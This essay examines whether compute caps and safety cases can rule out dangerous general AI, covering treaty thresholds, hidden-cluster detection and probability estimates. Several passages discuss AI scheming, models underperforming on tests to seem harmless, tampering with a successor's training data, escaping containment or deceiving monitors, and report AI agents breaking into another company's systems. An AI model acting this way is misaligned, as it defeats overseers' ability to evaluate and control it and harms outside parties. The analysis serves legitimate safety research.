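MIRI's draft treaty covers more of the exclusion argument than any other proposal in the table. Scher and colleagues would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP. They chose this limit because it is slightly below the compute used to train models that were close to the most advanced in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They expect models trained below the limit to be safe with the algorithms of that time, and the gap between the limit and those near-frontier models leaves some room for algorithms to improve.

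This argument relies on precedent. Between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, so people had plenty of experience with larger models than the cap allows. That experience is good evidence for known methods. However, many of the developers had published their models' parameters, and no treaty could stop people from using them. The draft therefore limits post-training to 10^23 FLOP, to prevent anyone from substantially improving an existing model. The article on training doesn't explicitly add successive rounds of post-training together, although inspectors would have to approve every round above 10^22 FLOP.

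Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would also need approval. The developer would submit its code and data, and on-site American and Chinese inspectors would check that the training used only methods from an approved list. The treaty's technical body could request copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model's abilities looked worrying. Scher and colleagues therefore don't treat everything below the cap as safe. Only runs below 10^22 FLOP could go ahead without oversight, so this lower threshold relies most directly on the argument that a run's compute can rule out general intelligence.

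The stated reasons for the 10^22 FLOP threshold are that models of that size have so far seemed harmless and that the threshold is convenient to enforce. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, take around a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, so hobbyists are unlikely to exceed it by accident. The same chips would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The draft would require larger clusters to be in monitored facilities. It would also allow the technical body to lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency, initially for thirty days.

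The draft treaty would restrict research on better methods for training general models, ways to train across scattered facilities, and more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues worry most about sudden advances. They cite one estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. They also warn that an approach other than deep learning might need far less compute, in which case the treaty wouldn't be robust.

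Each of these rules protects one of the premises. The approved list limits the class of methods in premise 2, and the research ban is meant to keep the compute requirement from falling. Inspections support premise 3, and the limit on post-training supports part of premise 4. The largest gap is in how finished models are used, since the draft mainly covers training. Scher and colleagues thought this acceptable in August 2025, when it wasn't obvious that existing models could speed up AI research very much by themselves. If a model could automate much of that research, they write, a treaty would also have to control how people use models, with much more intrusive monitoring.

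They acknowledge, regarding premise 2, that "nobody knows what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous AI capability levels", and they describe their figures as guesses that need further study. They prefer a cap that is probably too low because one that is too high could be catastrophic.

Treaty proposals also cite earlier treaties with numerical limits, such as the 1974 agreement that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. That agreement shows that rival governments can agree on a number. But kilotons measure the force of an explosion directly, whereas FLOPs measure only the computation used in training, and the resulting ability depends on the training method.

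### Should compute decide whether a run goes ahead?

Koessler and colleagues argue that compute should serve as a filter, not as a risk acceptance criterion, which is a rule that determines whether a dangerous activity may go ahead. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing must not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. That rule limits the risk of harm directly. Compute is a proxy for a model's abilities, which are themselves an imperfect proxy for harm, so they would base the decision mainly on tests of what the model can do.

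Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit abilities directly. But they argue that nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it, so the choice at that stage is between an imperfect limit and no limit. They want to stop developers from training dangerous systems, because someone could steal a trained system or use it to speed up AI research.

The disagreement depends on when the danger begins. If a model is dangerous only after release, its developer can train it, test it and withhold it if it fails, as Koessler and colleagues suggest. If the finished model could cause serious harm while still inside the company, those tests may come too late, and there is a good argument for forbidding large runs based on compute alone.

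That argument supports a cap's ban on larger runs, but not its permission for smaller ones. Uncertainty about abilities is a reason to forbid a run of 10^26 FLOP, not to be confident about a run of 10^23 FLOP. Koessler and colleagues' objection therefore still applies to runs below the cap, unless someone checks them another way. MIRI's inspections partly address this objection for runs above 10^22 FLOP.

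### Lower caps are harder to enforce

A low cap makes premise 2 easier to defend but premise 3 harder, because a violation takes fewer chips. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how small a hidden facility would have to be for inspectors to probably miss it. About 10,000 H100 chips draw 10 megawatts and need distinctive cooling equipment that satellites can detect. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A facility with 1,000 chips has cooling similar to a hotel's or supermarket's, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre shipping container.

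An H100 can sustain about 10^15 FLOP/s in training on the optimistic assumptions that Scher and colleagues use. At that speed, a hidden cluster would reach the proposed caps in roughly these times:

| Hidden chips | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | 3 years | 300 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 30 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |

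A container of chips could therefore exceed MIRI's cap in four months, while exceeding a cap of 10^27 FLOP within a few years would take a large facility, which satellites can usually find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude, however, that inspectors couldn't rule out a deliberately concealed cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Scher and colleagues propose tracking new chips from the factory and using sales records, interviews and whistleblowers to find existing ones. They admit that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. This problem would get worse if methods improved and the cap had to fall, which gives them another reason to restrict research.

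### A millionfold disagreement

The caps in the proposals range from 10^21 to 10^27 FLOP, a factor of a million. A range this wide is good evidence that nobody knows how much compute is safe.

Some of the disagreement has other causes. The drafters don't all want to prevent the same thing, and a cap meant to stop superintelligence can be higher than one meant to stop a model that automates AI research. They also differ in how much risk they accept and in what they think governments would sign. No drafter can cite a reliable lower bound on the compute that general intelligence requires, but one accurate to within a factor of ten would help show which caps could prevent it. If the bound were 10^28 FLOP, even the highest cap would be low enough, and the lowest would forbid a huge range of runs that couldn't produce general intelligence. If it were 10^25, the two caps of 10^27 would be too high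 to prevent it.

Miotti's first proposal has a cap of 10^21 FLOP, and his later one, with different co-authors, has a cap a million times higher. Algorithms improved in the meantime, so the compute needed for general intelligence should have fallen. A better estimate of that requirement might still have justified a higher cap, but the increase more likely reflects experience with larger models and a judgement about what governments would accept.

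For the methods of 2025, precedent supports a cap of 10^24 FLOP, because developers had trained dozens of models with more compute than that without producing anything that everyone accepts as general intelligence. Precedent gives little support to a cap of 10^27 FLOP, since few if any runs have been larger. It supports neither cap for methods nobody has invented yet. Every cap in the table except 10^21 FLOP permits runs as large as the estimate of the brain's lifetime compute.

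## Building the argument with probabilities and safety margins

A developer who can't prove that a training run is too small for general intelligence may still be able to show that it is probably too small. The conclusion is then a probability, such as "the chance that this run reaches threshold T is below 1%". Engineers in aviation and nuclear power use documents called safety cases to argue that a risk is small, and AI researchers have adapted the method.

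### Safety cases and inability arguments

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. The developer writes it, and an evaluator such as a regulator assesses it. For advanced AI, the case has to show that the probability of a catastrophe over a fixed period of use is below an agreed limit, such as 0.1%, with lower limits for worse outcomes. Clymer and colleagues also want evaluators to read a "risk case" for the opposite conclusion, as a court hears both sides in a trial.

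The simplest way to support a safety case is an inability argument, which claims that the system couldn't cause the harm in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computation. It usually has these steps:

1. A red team, a group of testers who play the attacker, works out how the system or its users could cause the harm.
2. The team designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that fails them couldn't carry out those plans.
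3. The developer fine-tunes the model on the proxy tasks, and it still fails.
4. The developer shows that fine-tuning reliably brings out such abilities, so the failure isn't due to poor training.
5. The developer shows that the model will stay incapable while people use and modify it.
6. The developer shows that the red team is nearly as good as real users at finding dangerous plans.

The last step is difficult because users may connect the model to software that the red team never considered. Clymer and colleagues suggest either arguing that such software will improve only slightly or tracking its progress and repeating the assessment.

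Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, apply the method to scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend. They break the risk into a product:

P(harm) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(causes harm, if it schemes)

Multiplying invented values of 5%, 20% and 10% gives a risk of 0.1%. One inability argument is that the first factor is small because the model can't reason well enough about its situation to scheme. Another is that the last factor is small because the model couldn't do unacceptable damage even if nobody tried to stop it. Balesni and colleagues warn that any numbers produced with current methods would very likely be miscalibrated, so they use the formula mainly to organise the reasoning.

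Ruling out general intelligence wouldn't necessarily make either factor small. A safety team that wants to use compute to show that a model can't scheme therefore needs a T that covers scheming.

### Making the claim before training

Steps 3 to 5 of the inability argument require a model that developers can fine-tune and test, so inability arguments normally rely on a finished system. Clymer and colleagues wrote mainly about decisions to deploy a model, although they think their framework could also cover decisions to continue training. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) goes further, arguing that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training it. Balesni and colleagues give a reason for starting early. A model that helps with its developer's research could tamper with its successor's training data before the public has access to either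 model.

Before training, a red team can still write the proxy tasks, but the developer has to predict the scores. Fine-tuning smaller models gives some evidence about what fine-tuning would bring out in the larger one, but such predictions have worked only over a short range. Every other step also becomes a forecast, including the estimate of what users will be able to do with the model using tools that may not exist yet.

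One advantage of the early claim is that a scheming model is less likely to undermine it. Balesni and colleagues worry that such a model might deliberately do badly in tests to seem harmless. A planned model can't do that because it doesn't exist yet, and the small models used for the prediction are less likely to be capable of it than the final one.

### A worked example

Suppose a company plans a run of 10^25 FLOP and wants to know the chance that this is enough to reach T. The numbers here are illustrative. The company's experts describe their uncertainty about the compute requirement R with a normal distribution over its base-10 logarithm, with a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 2. Their central estimate is therefore 10^28 FLOP, and they give roughly a two-thirds chance that R is between 10^26 and 10^30 FLOP.

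The chance that a run of C operations is enough is

P(R ≤ C) = Φ((log10 C − 28) / 2)

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For this run, (25 − 28) / 2 is −1.5, and Φ(−1.5) is about 7%.

This leaves out two things. First, post-training and heavy use might have the same effect as ten times more training compute, which adds 1 to the logarithm. Second, the experts based R on methods that are now two years old. If efficiency has grown threefold a year, the lowest of the earlier estimates, that adds a factor of nine, or 0.95. The run is then equivalent to about 10^26.95 FLOP, which is 0.52 standard deviations below the mean, and the chance rises to about 30%.

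If the company lowers T so that it also covers a system that can automate AI research, R might fall tenfold, to a mean of 27. The chance is then about one half, so the same planned run is no longer probably harmless.

The next table starts from the 30% case and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Chance that the run is enough |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Standard deviation of 1 | 15% |
| Standard deviation of 3 | 36% |
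| Mean of 27 | 49% |
| Efficiency growth of 10 times a year | 50% |
| Gain after training of 1,000 times | 68% |
| Run of 10^23 FLOP | 6% |

A run ten times larger, a tenfold larger gain after training and a requirement ten times lower all move the result by the same amount, half a standard deviation. The company knows the size of the run to within a few percent, but it may be wrong about R or the later gains by a factor of a hundred, so counting the FLOP more precisely would hardly improve the estimate.

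For very small probabilities, the width of the bell curve matters most. To reduce the chance to 0.1% with both gains included, the company would have to limit the run to 7 × 10^19 FLOP, which one modern chip performs in about two days. If the standard deviation were 1 instead of 2, the limit would be about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, more than a thousand times higher. A safety margin chosen without estimating this uncertainty could easily be a thousand times too small or too large.

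Nobody seriously worries that two days on one chip will produce general intelligence, so the lower tail of this curve is probably too fat. The argument from precedent gives a reason to cut it off. Suppose past runs show that R, for the methods of two years ago, is not below 10^25 FLOP. The company can then remove the part of the curve below 10^25 FLOP and rescale the rest. For its own run, this lowers the chance of general intelligence only from 30% to 25%, because most of the risk comes from the later gains. But a run of 10^23 FLOP is equivalent to only 9 × 10^24 FLOP even after a ninetyfold adjustment, so its chance falls from 6% to zero.

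The curve also applies only to known methods and their ordinary improvement, so it doesn't rule out a new design that learns as efficiently as the brain.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculated chance of zero can't be the whole answer, since the calculation depends on assumptions that could be false. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examine this problem for catastrophes that experts consider extremely unlikely. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the expert's argument is sound, then

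P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The expert's report gives only P(X | A), the probability of X if the argument is sound. In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. Multiplying these gives a one in a million chance that the report is flawed and the catastrophe happens, so the overall risk is about a thousand times higher than the report's figure.

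Here X is the run reaching T. Suppose a developer calculates a chance of 0.1%, an evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a 20% chance of reaching T. The overall chance is

0.001 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.011

or about 1.1%. If the developer improves the calculation until it gives exactly zero, the overall chance is still 1%. Beyond this point, more certainty inside the argument is worth almost nothing, and only a better reason to trust the argument helps.

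Serious flaws in published papers are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many papers also contain mistakes that never lead to a retraction. In a sample of papers from Nature and the British Medical Journal, about 11% of the statistical results had errors.

They recommend checking the theory, the model and the calculation separately for mistakes. In an exclusion argument, the theory might be that ability depends on effective compute. The model would include the bell curve and the exchange rates for later gains, and the calculation would include the FLOP count and the fitted constants. Calculation errors do happen, as the original Chinchilla fit showed.

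One objection is that doubt about an argument could equally mean the risk is lower than estimated. Ord and colleagues agree that this can happen in general, but if an argument gives a probability near zero, almost any alternative is higher. The correction therefore matters much more for an estimate of 0.1% than for the 30% in the worked example.

A second, independent argument reduces the risk of relying on a flawed one. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1%. The argument from precedent and a prediction from scaling laws are not fully independent, because both assume that the developer will use a familiar training method. A new method could invalidate both.

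These probabilities can be useful even if they are little better than guesses. *Probing the Improbable* concedes that nobody is likely to have accurate values for the second half of the formula, but finds that even crude ones help. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar point about the space shuttle Challenger, where the engineers who raised concerns had no large statistical trials to rely on either. When doing nothing is one of the choices, decision makers have to work with imprecise and disputed expert estimates. A developer who refuses to give a probability and then starts the run has still accepted some level of risk.

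### Forecasts and checkpoints

Large training runs regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints. Testers can compare these with the developer's forecast, so the developer doesn't have to rely on the forecast alone once training begins.

*Certified Safe* (2024) builds this into a licensing scheme based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft. A developer would need permission before starting a training run above a large compute threshold. Its application would include details of the model, a timetable, the security measures and estimates of how the model's abilities will progress. *Certified Safe* recommends estimating abilities at checkpoints to find out how predictable and manageable the progress is.

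Such forecasts can support a stopping rule. Suppose T requires 80% on a set of professional tasks, and the developer predicts 35% halfway through the run and 50% at the end. It adds a buffer of 10 points for ordinary forecasting error and agrees to pause if the halfway checkpoint scores above 45%. During the pause, it has to explain why the score was higher than predicted and make a new forecast. A score of 47% would trigger the pause despite being far below T, because it would show that the method behind the original claim was wrong by more than the developer had allowed for.

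The buffer has to cover the model's progress between tests as well as measurement error. Suppose a checkpoint at 10^25 FLOP turns out to be below T. Under the illustrative bell curve, ignoring later gains, the model has about a 5% chance of reaching T before compute grows another fourfold. If it is tested after every 20% rise in compute, the chance that it reaches T before the next test is about 0.6%. Frequent tests limit how far the model gets past T before anyone notices, but they don't make the whole run less likely to reach it.

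Testers also have to give each checkpoint the tools and post-training that the final model will have, or they will be measuring a weaker system. Even then, they can miss an ability that appears suddenly or one they have no test for.

### Company rules and the EU code

Anthropic used effective compute to decide when to test its models. Under the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a model needed a full assessment if its effective compute was at least four times that of the last model assessed, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The first trigger accounted for better algorithms, but it depended on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is disputed. If training runs stay the same size, effective compute quadruples in about fifteen months when algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and in about four months when efficiency grows 60-fold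 each year.

Anthropic rewrote the policy around Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports in February 2026, and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Without that pledge, the policy is less useful for an exclusion argument, because a forecast with a buffer protects people only if the developer stops when a model exceeds it.

OpenAI's rules depend on a model's abilities instead of its compute. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a High level, at which a model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical level, at which it also needs them during development. The company therefore has to know during training whether a model is about to become Critical. *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an earlier version, argues that thresholds need a safety margin because users will get more out of a model than its testers could.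 METR's *pre frontier safety framework*, a template for developers with less advanced models, begins with a threshold for general capability before it turns to particular hazards.

The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI allows a form of the argument from precedent. A provider can do less testing if its new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model whose risks were acceptable. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks and must not create new kinds of danger. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating work, but the provider can't complete the argument before training, even if it plans to use less compute than the reference model, because it needs the new model's benchmark scores.

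### Limits based on loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress by loss instead of compute. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports how well the company's models predict a fixed collection of held-out data. (Perplexity is another way of expressing loss.) Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on this and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can monitor their models better.

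Unlike a compute cap, a limit on loss doesn't become too loose when training algorithms improve. The experts in the worked example would no longer need the factor of nine for algorithmic progress, but they would have to estimate the loss at which T appears.

OpenAI's record shows how hard it is to predict abilities from loss. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and below 0.8 the company saw major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki stresses that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at those levels. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he expects more new abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. So a bell curve for the loss at which general intelligence appears would have to be very wide.

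Loss also doesn't reflect most of what happens after the main run. Step-by-step reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its loss, which Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists among the weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being nearly three years apart, and attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress in that time to post-training and reasoning. Someone who had used GPT-4's loss to set a ceiling on later models' capabilities would have missed that progress.

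Laboratories use different data, so their losses aren't directly comparable. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's collection, which consists of internal code, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that outsiders can't verify the figures.

### Safety cases for frontier runs

The largest developers no longer seem to base their case for new runs on the models being unable to cause serious harm. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

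The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three kinds of proposed evidence. Alignment training is meant to make the model behave as intended, for instance by not rewarding it when it cheats on a task. Containment keeps the model inside a secure environment. Monitoring detects harmful actions and can pause the run automatically. None of these measures depends on the model falling short of general intelligence. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that in August, while OpenAI's largest planned run was on hold, the company was also using smaller runs to gather evidence of alignment.

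Clymer and colleagues predicted in 2024 that as AI became more powerful, developers would rely first on a system's inability to cause harm, then on control measures, and then on evidence that the system is trustworthy. For some harms, developers can no longer argue inability. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, so it would make little sense to argue that a more capable successor couldn't break into another company's systems.

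OpenAI's proposal responds to dangers that existing models already pose, and a developer could believe that general intelligence is far off and still want good containment. Choosing safeguards is therefore not an admission that OpenAI's next run might produce general intelligence. But it does mean that the documentation for a frontier run may contain no claim about how capable the model could become, so a regulator who wants to exclude general intelligence would have to ask for that claim separately. For a run larger than any before it, the developer would have no precedent to cite, and the worked example suggests that an honest estimate of the probability of general intelligence could be far above 0.1%.

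OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published two months later, takes the same approach to capability limits. Developers could cross each threshold after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. The test for the first threshold should be whether people can still monitor the model.

Developers who use safeguards still need to predict a model's abilities. Clymer and colleagues describe a control argument as an inability argument with the narrower claim that the system and its users can't get around the protective measures. Before a run starts, the developer has to predict that the new model won't be able to escape its secure environment or deceive its monitors. The abilities needed to do either may be well below general intelligence, so a developer could have good reasons to expect that a run won't produce general intelligence and still be unable to show that the model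 will stay contained.
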